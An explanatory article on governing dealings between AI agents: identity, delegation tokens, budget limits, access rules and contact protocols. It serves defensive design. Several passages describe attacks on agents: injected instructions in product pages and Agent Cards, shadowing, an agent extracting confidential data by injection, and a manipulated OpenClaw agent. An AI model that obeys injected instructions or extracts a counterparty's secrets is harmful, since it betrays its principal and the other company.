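# Governing negotiation and interaction between AI agents with access rules and coordination protocols

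## Agents, principals and the rules between them

Governing interaction between AI agents involves the rules, technical protocols and institutions that determine which agents may deal with one another, what their messages mean and who is responsible for the outcome. An AI agent is a system, built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps using software tools such as a web browser, a payment service or a company database. So far, most agents have dealt only with their users and with ordinary software. But companies now deploy agents to negotiate with suppliers and answer customers, and some of those customers have begun to use their own agents.

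### Who acts for whom

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that runs in a loop, planning how to make progress, acting through its tools and observing the result. Software around the model turns the model's text into actions, feeds the results back, and can hold the agent at a checkpoint until a person approves. A program without this loop, such as a chatbot that answers one prompt, does not count as an agent. One design can run as many separate instances, each with its own history, so a large firm's "procurement agent" may be dozens of processes at once. Reid and colleagues use words like "negotiates" and "colludes" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without claiming human-like intent.

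The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent. These are often the same company, but if a firm buys an agent as a service from a specialist supplier, the supplier may be the operator and the firm the principal. The counterparty is the agent on the other side of an interaction, or that agent's principal.

The meaning of "principal" varies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term for itself, the operators who build products on those models, and the end users, because it is concerned with how Claude should weigh their different wishes. A narrower sense is more useful for dealings between companies, because a supplier mainly wants to know who will pay.

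Whether there is a governance problem can depend on the difference between principal and operator. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week classified market for the company's San Francisco employees, Claude interviewed people about what they might sell or buy, and each person's agent received $100 to spend. The agents closed 186 deals for real goods. Each employee was a principal with their own interests, but Anthropic operated the market and the agents on both sides of every deal. If a seller's agent had begun to lie to buyers, the company could have inspected it, changed its instructions or stopped it.

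Two companies that each run their own agent have no such position. The buyer cannot see how the supplier has configured its agent or what state that agent is in, and each company's logs, identity systems and monitoring stop at its own boundary. Reid and colleagues call this cross-organisational opacity, and they pair it with irreversibility. Once an agent has committed its principal to a deal or handed over data, the principal cannot undo this alone. It has to ask the other side, invoke a contract or go to court, all of which happen at human speed, while the agents may have closed the deal in seconds. The usual discipline of employment does not carry over either, since nobody can dismiss or sue an agent. A company can have excellent internal controls and still be exposed, because those controls cover only its own side of the interaction.

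### A purchase of servers

Reid and colleagues give an example of how such a deal can go wrong even though no one acts in bad faith. A company authorises a procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware and sends it to an online marketplace, where suppliers' sales agents negotiate and close deals. Maintenance problems prolong the negotiation for several days. Partway through, the company realises that it meant to authorise $10,000 and corrects the limit in its access-management system. But the procurement agent checked its authority only at the start, and it closes a deal above the corrected limit. The supplier has done nothing wrong, and in practice the buyer's recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

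Negotiation between two AI agents is still partly hypothetical. The software company Pactum already supplies agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set parameters, but a human negotiates for the supplier. Reid and colleagues regard using agents on both sides as a near-term extension of that system. In consultations with a selection of industry representatives up to mid-2026, they also found that organisations rarely connect several agents by design, even internally.

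Access rules, coordination protocols and institutions all govern the purchase. Access rules determine whether an agent may connect to a system and what it may do there. For example, the marketplace might let the procurement agent read catalogues and submit offers but not edit listings. Coordination protocols set the format, meaning and order of messages. Two open protocols cover part of this, A2A for exchanges between agents and MCP for an agent's use of tools. Agents that share a format can still interpret the same message differently. A field labelled "deadline" may be the dispatch date for one company and the arrival date for the other, and each agent then acts correctly on its own reading. Institutions decide what the rules are and what happens after a breach. In the server case, they are the marketplace with its terms of participation, any arbitrator those terms name, and ultimately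 the courts.

Any of three measures could have caught the mishap. An access rule that made the agent's authority expire every few hours would have forced a review of the limit. A protocol could have required both agents to send back a structured statement of the terms before either committed, giving the buyer's staff something to check. The marketplace could have imposed a cooling-off period. The buyer can introduce only the access rule without others' cooperation. The exchange of terms requires a sales agent that supports the same message, and the cooling-off period requires a marketplace willing to impose it on suppliers.

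### One governor, several, or none

How much a company can arrange alone therefore depends on where the agents meet. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation sets the objectives and permissions of every agent in the system, and it can trust the agents because it knows where they came from. *Project Deal* is an example, even though its buyers and sellers wanted opposite things. Errors can still cascade from one agent to the next, but whoever has to fix them has the power to do so.

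Federated governance means that several organisations run agents under one agreed set of rules, as in the server purchase. The arrangement combines an agreement about obligations, liability and disputes with shared infrastructure (message formats, identity systems and monitoring across all participants). The participants may write the rules jointly, or a mediator such as a marketplace may set them. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries work within the framework of the International Civil Aviation Organization. In their usage, an "organisation" can also be a division or a team, so two departments of one firm may need a federated arrangement between their agents.

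An open environment has no shared rules or common authority, as when a procurement agent searches the web and finds an unknown sales agent. Reid and colleagues advise companies to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first, because an adversary can easily fake a record of good behaviour. A company that enters anyway can restrict its agent to a narrow task with few tools. Or it can keep a capable, general-purpose agent and rely on standards and public registries that participants adopt voluntarily, though most of these are immature. Reid and colleagues call this voluntary system polycentric governance.

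The three settings are an analytical scheme, which its authors drew from the literature and from conversations with industry, and they do not measure how many dealings fall into each. The boundaries between them are also less firm than their names suggest. If the sales agent sends a link to continue on another messaging service and the procurement agent follows it, the rest of the negotiation takes place outside the marketplace's rules. The buyer may not notice that its agent has moved from a federation into the open setting. In a similar proof of concept, the security firm Zenity Labs manipulated an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, into accepting messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram.

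### What has to exist outside the agent

Much research on AI safety tries to improve the agent itself, through training or better instructions. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argue that this is useful but insufficient. They compare it to driver training, which makes roads safer but doesn't remove the need for traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. Developers have not found a way to make a model fully resistant to manipulation, so a company may want further assurance before it lets an agent spend money. Controls outside the agent also matter between companies, because a buyer cannot retrain its supplier's agent.

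Chan and colleagues use the term agent infrastructure for technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that mediate and influence what agents do to their surroundings. They give it three functions. Attribution ties actions and properties to particular agents, users or other parties. Interaction infrastructure shapes how agents deal with counterparties. Response infrastructure detects harmful actions and remedies them. Under these headings they list nine kinds of infrastructure, which would do the following in the server purchase:

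| Function | Infrastructure | Role in the server purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Links the procurement agent to the buyer as a legal entity |
| Attribution | Certification | Lets the supplier check a claim, for instance that a person reviews large orders |
| Attribution | Agent IDs | Distinguish this running instance from the buyer's other agents |
| Interaction | Agent channels | Separate agent traffic from human traffic, so that the marketplace can suspend the agents alone |
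| Interaction | Oversight layers | Flag the order and let the buyer's staff reject it |
| Interaction | Inter-agent communication | Carries offers and acceptances |
| Interaction | Commitment devices | Hold the payment in escrow until the servers arrive |
| Response | Incident reporting | Collects and filters reports of fraud or malfunction |
| Response | Rollbacks | Void the order that exceeded the limit |

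The list of research directions is presented as incomplete. Some entries build on familiar practice, such as banks voiding fraudulent payments, while others barely exist for agents.

The entries also differ in how much cooperation they need. An agent ID is useless if the other side does not recognise it, and a message protocol needs two parties that use it. By contrast, Chan and colleagues consider oversight layers and rollbacks immediately useful when an agent malfunctions, even if few others adopt them. That seems right for oversight layers but too generous for rollbacks once a deal involves another company, since the buyer cannot void an order without the supplier or the marketplace. Chan and colleagues themselves expect merchants to resist rollbacks, because demand would be hard to predict if orders could be voided after the sale.

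### Signatures, tokens and injected instructions

A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the buyer signs a statement that its agent may spend up to $20,000, the supplier can verify that the statement came from the buyer and nobody has altered it since. Anthropic is considering a similar approach, in which users sign documents that set out an agent's powers and limits, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*.

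An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that states what its holder may do at a particular service. OAuth, a widely used login standard, issues these tokens so that software can act in a user's account without the user's password. Chan and colleagues point out that an OAuth token cannot link one agent's activity across several counterparties or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

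Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. A supplier's product page might contain a hidden instruction for visiting agents to accept the list price. The planted text can also include an instruction to pass it on, which lets it spread between agents and companies like a computer virus.

Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 injection attempts within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. The attacker can also be the other agent in a negotiation. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, and The Insider reports that in one of them an agent tried to extract confidential information from its counterparty through an injection.

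### What "bounded" and "auditable" mean

An agent is bounded if its limits hold even when the agent errs or the counterparty is hostile. A spending limit written into the agent's instructions does not bound it, because the model may misread the limit, lose track of it over a long negotiation, or follow an injected instruction that contradicts it. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) also describes language models as poorly suited to enforcing financial limits by themselves, though the company is promoting a rule-based alternative. The limit must be enforced by software outside the model, such as a payment system that declines any order above it. A limit stored outside the model can still fail if it isn't checked at the moment of commitment. In the server case, the buyer kept the limit in a separate system, but the purchase went through because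 nothing compared the final price with the limit then in force.

An agent can stay within its bounds and still make bad decisions. A procurement agent could, for example, pay $9,900 for obsolete servers without exceeding its spending limit. Limits on individual agents also don't determine the agents' combined effects. A group of pricing agents can obey every individual rule and still settle on prices that competition would not have produced.

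An interaction is auditable if an outsider, such as an arbitrator or a regulator, can reconstruct the events from records without taking either party's word for them. For the server purchase, an arbitrator would need the messages, the agreed price, the time when the buyer corrected its limit, and evidence of which agent sent the acceptance and for whom. The two companies' ordinary logs may not supply this, because nothing links the entries in one to those in the other. Reid and colleagues propose that each participant sign the record of its own agents' actions, that a shared identity system connect the records, and that the log reveal any later alteration.

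A signature commits a company to its account of events but does not prove that the account is true. The arbitrator therefore needs the records of both sides, since a false entry in one may contradict the other. Even a complete reconstruction may not show who was at fault, because some failures arise from how several agents respond to one another, and no single agent's log contains a mistake.

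## Proving who an agent is and whom it acts for

A supplier's sales agent on the marketplace receives an offer for servers that appears to come from the buyer's procurement agent. Before accepting, the supplier needs to know whether that agent really sent the message (authenticity), which company or person is responsible for the agent (accountability), what that principal has allowed it to do (authority), and whether the agent and its principal deserve trust (trustworthiness). People often treat these as one question, perhaps because a call from a familiar buyer's known number seems to answer them all.

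With software, identity, authority and trustworthiness are separate questions. A fraudster's agent can sign every message correctly. A reputable company's agent can try to spend more than the company allows, and an agent that stays within its limits can still be unreliable. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes authentication, which confirms an identity, from authorization, which determines what that identity may do, and auditability, which lets all parties check that nobody has altered the claims and credentials. The paper has no separate term for trustworthiness, and the usual identity techniques do little to establish it.

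| Technique | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature with the agent's key | Authenticity of a message | Who controls the key |
| Signed Agent Card | Authenticity of the agent's published description | Whether the description is true |
| Agent ID bound to a legal entity | Accountability | What the agent may do |
| Delegation token | Authority, plus accountability if it names the principal | How much of the budget remains |
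| Shared spending counter | Authority at the moment of purchase | Whether the purchase is sensible |
| Certification | The one property that the certifier checked | The rest of the agent's conduct |

### Control of a key

An agent proves its identity by showing that it controls a secret key, since anyone could type its name into a message. Typically, the other party's system sends a new random number, the agent signs it with the secret key, and the system checks the signature against the public key in the agent's credential. Because the number changes each time, an eavesdropper can't impersonate the agent by replaying an old signature.

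In June 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, discussed a design for agents based on this principle. According to the minutes (IETF, 2026), the design relies on a credential with cryptographic proof of ownership and gives no weight to an identifier alone. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) would make such proof compulsory between organisations. It would also require credentials to expire within hours or days, while the agent's identifier would stay the same when its keys change. The paper is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF, and has no official standing.

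Many access tokens lack this link to a key, so whoever holds the token can use it. If an injected instruction makes the procurement agent paste its token into a chat, the attacker can spend with it. An OAuth extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession prevents this by making the token useless without the agent's key. The survey *AI Identity* (2026) covers another remedy, a token vault, which keeps the credential and gives the agent only a reference to it. The agent then cannot leak the credential, but an attacker who controls the agent can still make it request a purchase through the vault.

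### What a signed Agent Card proves

Under A2A, the procurement agent gets the sales agent's address by downloading the supplier's Agent Card, which also describes the sales agent's skills. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, recounts two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks described. In shadowing, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so the buyer's offers go to the attacker. In context poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions and example prompts, which the buyer's model then reads.

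A2A gained a signature field in version 0.3, and version 1.0 fixed the exact procedure for filling and checking it:

1. **Put the card in canonical form.** The card is a JSON file, a text format made of named fields. Two files can hold identical fields in a different order or with different spacing, and a signature on one would fail on the other. The supplier therefore rewrites the card under the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which fixes order and spacing. It leaves out the signature block, because a signature cannot cover itself.
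2. **Sign it.** The supplier signs the resulting text with its secret key and attaches the signature to the card. A short header names the algorithm, the key and the web address where the matching public key is available.
3. **Fetch the key.** The buyer's software downloads the card, reads the header and retrieves the public key.
4. **Verify.** The software puts the card into canonical form again and checks the signature. If anyone has changed even one character of the agent's address, the check fails.

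Signing is vulnerable to impostors because the card supplies the address of the key. A fraudster can write a new card under the supplier's name, sign it with their own key and point the header at their own key set, and every verification step will succeed. Signing prevents tampering with a supplier's card, but it stops an impostor only if the buyer already knows which keys or web domains belong to the supplier. Ghumare therefore separates verification from trust, so the buyer first verifies the signature and then decides whether to deal with the organisation behind the key. A2A has no standard registry to help with that decision.

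A signature also does not make the contents of the card safe. A real supplier can sign a false claim about its stock, or a description that contains an injected instruction, and the card will verify. The signature is still useful because it prevents the simplest form of shadowing and gives the buyer evidence if the supplier later denies its description.

### From borrowed logins to delegation tokens

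An authentic message may still come from an agent with no right to buy anything. Many agents now use their user's login, for example when they operate a website through a browser. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and criticises it because outside services cannot detect that an agent is acting. If an order turns out to be a mistake, nobody can tell from the supplier's log whether the buyer's employee or the agent placed it, because the log shows the employee's name in both cases.

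South and colleagues propose authenticated delegation, which is meant to let a third party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. Their digitally signed credential contains the agent's identity and properties, information about the user, and the scope of the permission. It builds on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that confirms who has logged in.

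In the flight-booking example, the booking service stores the traveller's credit card and enforces the spending limit. The agent's credential only lets it make a purchase through that service, and the traveller doesn't paste the card number into the agent's prompt.

A credential can also list what an agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The patient's file includes a specialist's video assessment, which the agent can't process, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it hasn't used all the information. If the credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked a human to review the video. The example assumes that the issuer knows the agent's limitations and reports them honestly.

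More recent proposals build on existing standards to issue such a token. In the on-behalf-of method that *AI Identity* describes, the agent sends its own credential and the user's token to an authorization server, which returns a new token with separate fields for the user and the agent. The supplier can then block a malfunctioning agent without blocking the buyer's staff, and its log records both the user and the agent. For dealings between companies, King and colleagues add a gateway that exchanges the buyer's internal token for one that is valid only in the supplier's system.

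The supplier also has to prove its identity. South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent submitting a claim to an insurer's agent. If the agents don't check each other's identity, an outsider could pose as the hospital and file fraudulent claims, and the insurer might reject genuine claims out of caution.

A valid delegation token shows only that the principal granted a permission. The agent still holds that token when it follows an injected instruction to buy from the wrong supplier. Payment mandates reduce this risk by recording approval for a particular purchase. *AgentCap* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, includes a trust score in each token. But the score reflects the issuer's judgement when the token was issued, so the supplier still has to decide how much to rely on it.

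### One $20,000 limit and two sub-agents

Delegation becomes harder when an agent passes on part of its authority. Suppose the procurement agent is allowed to spend up to $20,000 on hardware before Friday, and it has one sub-agent buy the servers and another buy the network equipment.

An agent that assigns work to two sub-agents could share its own token with both. At an IETF meeting in July 2026, Karthik Rampalli warned that the supplier would then see every request as coming from the agent that assigned the work, whichever sub-agent sent it. Giving each sub-agent its own token avoids this problem, but then something must guarantee that a sub-agent never receives more authority than its parent had.

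*AgentCap* expresses the guarantee as a comparison between a parent token and a child token. The gateway accepts the child only if

*a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e* and *d′ < d*.

*a* is the permitted action, *r* the resource it applies to, *b* the budget, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of times the holder may delegate further. Marked symbols are the child's values. The child's action and resource must match the parent's exactly, and its budget can't be larger or its expiry later. Because *d* falls at every step, the chain must end. *AgentCap* counts its budget in tool calls, but the same comparison works for dollars.

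Other designs can also narrow the kinds of permission an agent passes on. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a sub-agent receives only the overlap between its parent's scope and its own role. If the procurement agent may buy servers and network equipment, and the sub-agent's role covers servers and software licences, the sub-agent may buy only servers. Software outside the agents computes the overlap, so no agent can widen its scope through persuasion. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) requires the recipient to validate the whole chain, since an invalid grant higher up would undermine every token derived from it.

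If the procurement agent issues two tokens for $15,000 each, both pass, because the rule compares each token only with its parent, which has a $20,000 limit. Together they permit $30,000 of spending, so a buyer who checks every token can still overspend by $10,000.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) traces the problem to the fact that spending uses up a budget. Two sub-agents can both have permission to read a catalogue without conflict, but only one of them can spend the last dollar. The paper gives the example of AIP, an identity protocol whose tokens each carry a dollar ceiling. AIP leaves the total across tokens to the software that runs the agents.

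A shared counter that starts at $20,000 solves the problem. When the server agent reserves $12,000, the counter drops to $8,000. The network agent's request for $11,000 then fails, even though its token allows $15,000. The check and the deduction have to happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise both agents could read a balance of $20,000 at the same moment and go ahead.

In *AgentCap*, anyone can verify a token's signature without contacting the issuer, which is convenient between companies, but checking the remaining budget or whether the token has been revoked requires a gateway. A supplier that checks only the signature can't know what the other sub-agent has just bought elsewhere. Every order must therefore pass through the buyer's gateway or payment system, and if that system goes down, purchasing stops. But this also gives the buyer one place to correct a mistaken limit, at least for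 orders its agents have not yet committed to.

The buyer could also divide the money in advance. *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, subtracts a child agent's allowance from its parent's budget. The procurement agent might give $12,000 of its $20,000 to the server agent and the remaining $8,000 to the network agent. The two agents then don't need a shared counter, but each still needs its own running balance. Without one, the server agent could present its $12,000 token to two suppliers and place a $10,000 order with each. Dividing the budget can also leave money with an agent that doesn't need it. If the servers cost $13,000 and the network equipment $5,000, the server order fails even though the total is below $20,000.

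Mistakes in such code can let an agent spend more than it should. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative allowances, so an agent with $20,000 that gave a child agent minus $5,000 would have ended up with $25,000. The next version fixed the error. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 incidents in which agents overran a budget, though the overruns came from running language models, not from purchases from suppliers. It also tests a remedy, which kept all 90 runs within budget. But the task in that test ended by itself, and the rival tool failed to run because its interface had changed, so the result gives little reason to prefer either tool.

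When a sub-agent needs more authority than it received, A2A lets it pause the task and pass a request back up the chain. Ghumare warns against sending the credential back along the same route, since every agent on the way could read it.

### Agent IDs and cheap identities

Tokens and signatures help with accountability only if they can be traced to someone the supplier can invoice or sue. An agent ID alone cannot do this, so another credential has to link it to a principal. For instance, a bank or company register could sign a statement that a certain key belongs to the buyer. King and colleagues want identifiers that can be linked to an accountable operator or owner in this way. They also want each community of agents to specify whose credentials it accepts. The choice of issuers matters because an impostor will go to the most careless one.

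When identities aren't linked to a principal, one party can easily create many of them. Suppose the marketplace lets each agent reserve five discounted servers. A reseller can generate 200 keys in seconds, register 200 agents and reserve 1,000 servers. This is called a Sybil attack. Neither authentication nor the access rule detects it, because every signature is valid and each agent obeys the limit. The same method can be used to inflate reviews or to let a banned trader return under a new name.

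Such an attack is profitable as long as an extra identity brings in more than it costs. The marketplace can raise the cost, for example by requiring a deposit for each agent, but this also burdens an honest company that runs hundreds of them. A limit per principal is better targeted, because if each verified company can have only five servers, the number of agents it runs no longer matters. The reseller could still set up shell companies, but that takes money and paperwork, so the limit deters small frauds more than large ones.

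For individuals, South and colleagues mention personhood credentials, which can show that a real person is behind an account without revealing that person's name. A platform could use these credentials to admit agents while counting the humans they represent. They fit business dealings less well, since a company's right to buy servers doesn't depend on how many people it employs.

### The privacy objection

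If every agent used the same permanent ID everywhere, suppliers could compare their logs. They might discover that a buyer had asked five of them about 300 servers, infer that it was about to expand, and raise their prices. The risk is more personal for someone whose agent contacts a clinic, a debt adviser and a divorce lawyer in the same week. Each needs some information about the client, but doesn't need to know that the client is contacting the other two.

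Defenders of agent credentials can reply with selective disclosure, which lets the holder prove one claim without showing the rest. In a common version, the issuer combines each claim with a random value and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that can't feasibly be reversed to recover the claim. The issuer then signs the list of hashes. The buyer can prove that it is a registered company by revealing that claim and its random value. The supplier recomputes the hash and checks that it is on the signed list, while the buyer's other details stay hidden.

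Hiding details also helps in negotiation, because a seller that reads a $20,000 spending limit in the buyer's token learns roughly how far it can push the price. The buyer would rather prove only that the final price is within its limit, which requires a more advanced cryptographic proof or a payment provider that checks the limit privately.

Selective disclosure only partly answers the objection. The signed list of hashes is the same each time the buyer presents it, so two suppliers can still recognise the buyer unless the buyer uses a fresh credential with each. A delivery address or bank account may identify the buyer anyway. Privacy also conflicts with protection against Sybil attacks, because a party that nobody can recognise can return as someone new. One compromise is a credential that produces the same pseudonym on every visit to one marketplace and unrelated pseudonyms elsewhere.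 The marketplace can then enforce its limit per customer, but it can't use the pseudonym to track customers on other sites, and those sites can't use it to recognise customers the marketplace has banned.

A single universal ID is also hard to justify on practical grounds. King and colleagues doubt that anyone could govern one global namespace, and they recommend identities for particular settings with explicit trust between them. South and colleagues similarly suggest separate credentials for a person's work and private life. People with separate credentials can still be held accountable if an issuer keeps their real names and reveals them under agreed conditions, such as a court order, but the issuer then holds records worth stealing.

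### Standards at NIST and the IETF

Reid and colleagues (August 2026) list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started to consult on the subject. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in February. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on the standards and technologies already in use, auditing, and protection against prompt injection.

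The paper sets no requirements. Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards* quotes the NIST centre responsible as "interested in launching a project" to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a conference talk for 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses. That number indicates strong interest but doesn't help a company decide which credentials to accept.

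Several IETF working groups cover this subject. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply existing standards to agents and where gaps remain, without proposing a new protocol. Like the draft by King and colleagues, it began as an individual draft with no formal standing. It then went to WIMSE, a working group on the identity of workloads, which are running pieces of software that serve a specific purpose. At the July meeting, several participants supported the draft, one objected that it conflated definitions, and another doubted that every agent counts as a workload.

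By September the working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, but it may still rewrite or abandon it. The draft by King and colleagues, by contrast, was due to expire on 16 September 2026, because an Internet-Draft lapses after six months unless renewed. Both documents are proposals rather than standards, even if a supplier advertises compliance with them.

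The underlying specifications are also late. The WIMSE charter, reproduced in *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, set March 2025 as the date for submitting the group's main token specification. In July 2026 the group was still revising its documents on credentials and architecture.

Another new IETF working group, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), covers how a client finds an agent and learns its basic public details. Its charter, approved by October, requires the group to protect the integrity of that information but excludes managing agent identities and evaluating trust. WIMSE's charter excludes personal identities. Companies may therefore get a standard way to find an agent and authenticate its software well before they get a common way to establish who is responsible for it. Until then, a buyer and a supplier have to agree, directly or through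 their marketplace, whose assurance of that responsibility they will accept.

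## Deciding whether another party's agent may enter

After verifying who the procurement agent is and whom it acts for, the supplier still has to decide whether to let the agent in and what to allow it to do. The decision can take into account the identity of the agent and its principal, the agent's stated purpose, the authority it can prove and the price it offers. The supplier's system can then refuse the agent, admit it as a guest, admit it with limits or charge it.

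An agent's stated purpose is the weakest of these inputs, because a signature cannot prove what the agent intends. An agent that asks for the price of every server in the catalogue may be comparing offers for a customer or copying the list for a competitor, and its requests look the same in both cases. A cautious supplier therefore relies more on limits that contain the damage if the stated purpose is false, such as a cap on how many prices an agent can look up in an hour.

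Most designs offer several levels of access rather than blocking all agents or giving them the user's full access. The website of the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for agents that act for individual consumers, gives the example of a hotel where any agent may search for rooms, an agent whose user has signed in may also see reservations, and booking a room requires the user's approval. Shopify's developer guide *Build commerce agents with UCP* likewise has agents identify themselves to obtain an access tier.

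### Requests and enforced rules

Websites have long used a text file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to avoid certain pages. If a crawler (a program that collects web pages in bulk) ignores the file, the server sends the page anyway. The technical standard for robots.txt, published in 2022, states that the file's rules are not a form of access authorisation. With a password, a firewall or a rate limit, by contrast, the server withholds the page from anyone who doesn't meet the condition.

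A rule in robots.txt also depends on crawlers giving their real names. Each crawler sends a name with its requests, but the name is ordinary text that anyone can change. A site that bars a particular crawler therefore stops it only if the crawler's operator leaves the name unchanged.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, tested whether bots obey robots.txt by varying the file on their own institution's websites. Over 40 days they followed 130 bots that declared their names and many anonymous ones. The bots complied less often as the rules became stricter, and some kinds, including the crawlers behind AI search engines, rarely downloaded the file. TollBit, a company that sells AI firms paid access to websites, reported that about 13% of AI bot requests to its customers' sites ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about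 3% at the end of 2024. The academic study deserves more weight because TollBit profits from the impression that voluntary rules are failing, but the study covers only one institution.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, tested Perplexity's AI search engine in August 2025. It set up new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all bots from them, and asked Perplexity about their contents. Perplexity answered in detail. Cloudflare also reported that when it blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, similar requests arrived labeled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity denied that this traffic was its own.

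Figures like these count both programs that disobey robots.txt and programs whose operators believe the file doesn't cover them. Perplexity's documentation distinguishes its general crawler from a program that fetches pages in response to a user's question, which generally ignores robots.txt. The reasoning is that a person's browser doesn't consult the file either. This argument is at least plausible for a shopping agent, which visits a few pages for one customer and doesn't copy the whole site. But the site can't easily tell such an agent from a crawler. According to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra's Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*, only 23% of merchants can clearly identify AI-driven traffic, so most would struggle to enforce any rule written for agents.

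### Signed requests and a price for entry

A site can enforce a rule about a named visitor only if nobody else can use the name. HTTP Message Signatures, an existing internet standard, makes this possible by letting the sender sign chosen parts of each web request, which the site checks before it answers. Cloudflare and others apply the method to crawlers under the name Web Bot Auth. *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), an individual proposal submitted to the IETF, would extend it to every request an agent makes and protect against theft by tying the signing key to the agent's access token.

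Signing requests helps honest operators more than it hinders dishonest ones. A site can identify a well-behaved agent by its signature and add it to an allowlist, while an operator who wants to hide an agent can leave its requests unsigned. The site could refuse all unsigned automated traffic, but it would first have to distinguish that traffic from human visitors.

Reliable names also make it possible to charge. Cloudflare introduced a system called pay-per-crawl in July 2025, in which the owner of a site chooses to allow, block or charge each crawler. A paid visit works as follows:

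1. The crawler sends a signed request for a page.
2. The server answers with the code 402, which means "Payment Required", and states a price.
3. The crawler either gives up or repeats the request with a line that accepts the price.
4. The server delivers the page, and Cloudflare records the charge, collects the money and passes it on to the site.

The crawler can save a step by stating in its first request the most it will pay. If the site's price is lower, the crawler pays that price. Without the signature, anyone could incur charges in another company's name.

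Cloudflare is the intermediary in this arrangement, but an agent can also send payment with the request itself. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* reports the launch of a foundation to oversee x402, an open standard that Coinbase created for such payments and named after the HTTP 402 status code. An agent that needs one article or one database query could pay for it without first opening an account.

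A publisher that charges for a page may also need to specify what the buyer can do with it. For example, it might accept a summary in a search result but object to the use of its articles for training. Publishers can state such terms in machine-readable licences. Under Really Simple Licensing, a format that several publishers and web companies launched in 2025, a line in robots.txt points to a licence file that can set terms such as attribution, a fee per crawl or a fee each time an AI system uses the work in an answer. A crawler can ignore the licence unless the server withholds the page. The licence may still matter in court, because an operator whose crawler has downloaded the terms will find it harder to claim ignorance of them.

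A fixed licence offers everyone the same terms. Some legal scholars have proposed letting agents bargain over copyright instead, with one agent representing the author and another the company that wants the work. A photographer with 5,000 pictures can't negotiate a fee of a few cents for each with every AI developer, but an agent could do so at little cost, and works that now go unlicensed might earn something.

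A photographer's agent can bargain with a developer only if it can credibly refuse permission to use the pictures. If the developer can download them anyway, or if a court decides that training on them requires no permission, the agent has nothing to sell. Authors might also do better by licensing through a collective than through thousands of separate agents, since a large developer can do without any one of them but not without most of them. Agents could make licensing cheaper, but the price would still depend on copyright law and on how well sites enforce their access rules.

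### Contact by permission in SAGA

Rules for websites are written for visitors to a company's public address. Someone who runs a personal agent must instead decide which other agents may contact it at all. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) designed and built a system for this in *SAGA*. Its central registry, the Provider, records users, agents and each user's rules about who may get in touch.

Suppose Alice's calendar agent wants to arrange a meeting with Bob's. SAGA handles the contact in these steps:

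1. Alice and Bob register with the Provider. An outside identity service confirms that each is human, so that agents can't register more agents by themselves.
2. Each user registers an agent. Bob generates its keys and signs a description of its network address and device, and the Provider adds a signature of its own. Bob also deposits a stock of one-time public keys and keeps the matching secrets on his device.
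3. Bob sets a contact policy, which lists the users and agents that may approach his agent and how many keys each may draw.
4. Alice's agent asks the Provider for Bob's agent. If the policy permits the contact, the Provider returns the address and one of Bob's one-time keys.
5. The two agents compute a shared secret by a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each combines its own secret key with the other's public key and both arrive at the same value. Nobody who sees only the public keys can calculate it.
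6. Bob's agent creates an access token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, encrypts it with the shared secret and sends it to Alice's agent.
7. Alice's agent attaches the token to each message, and the two communicate directly over an encrypted connection. When the token runs out, Alice's agent has to return to the Provider for another key.

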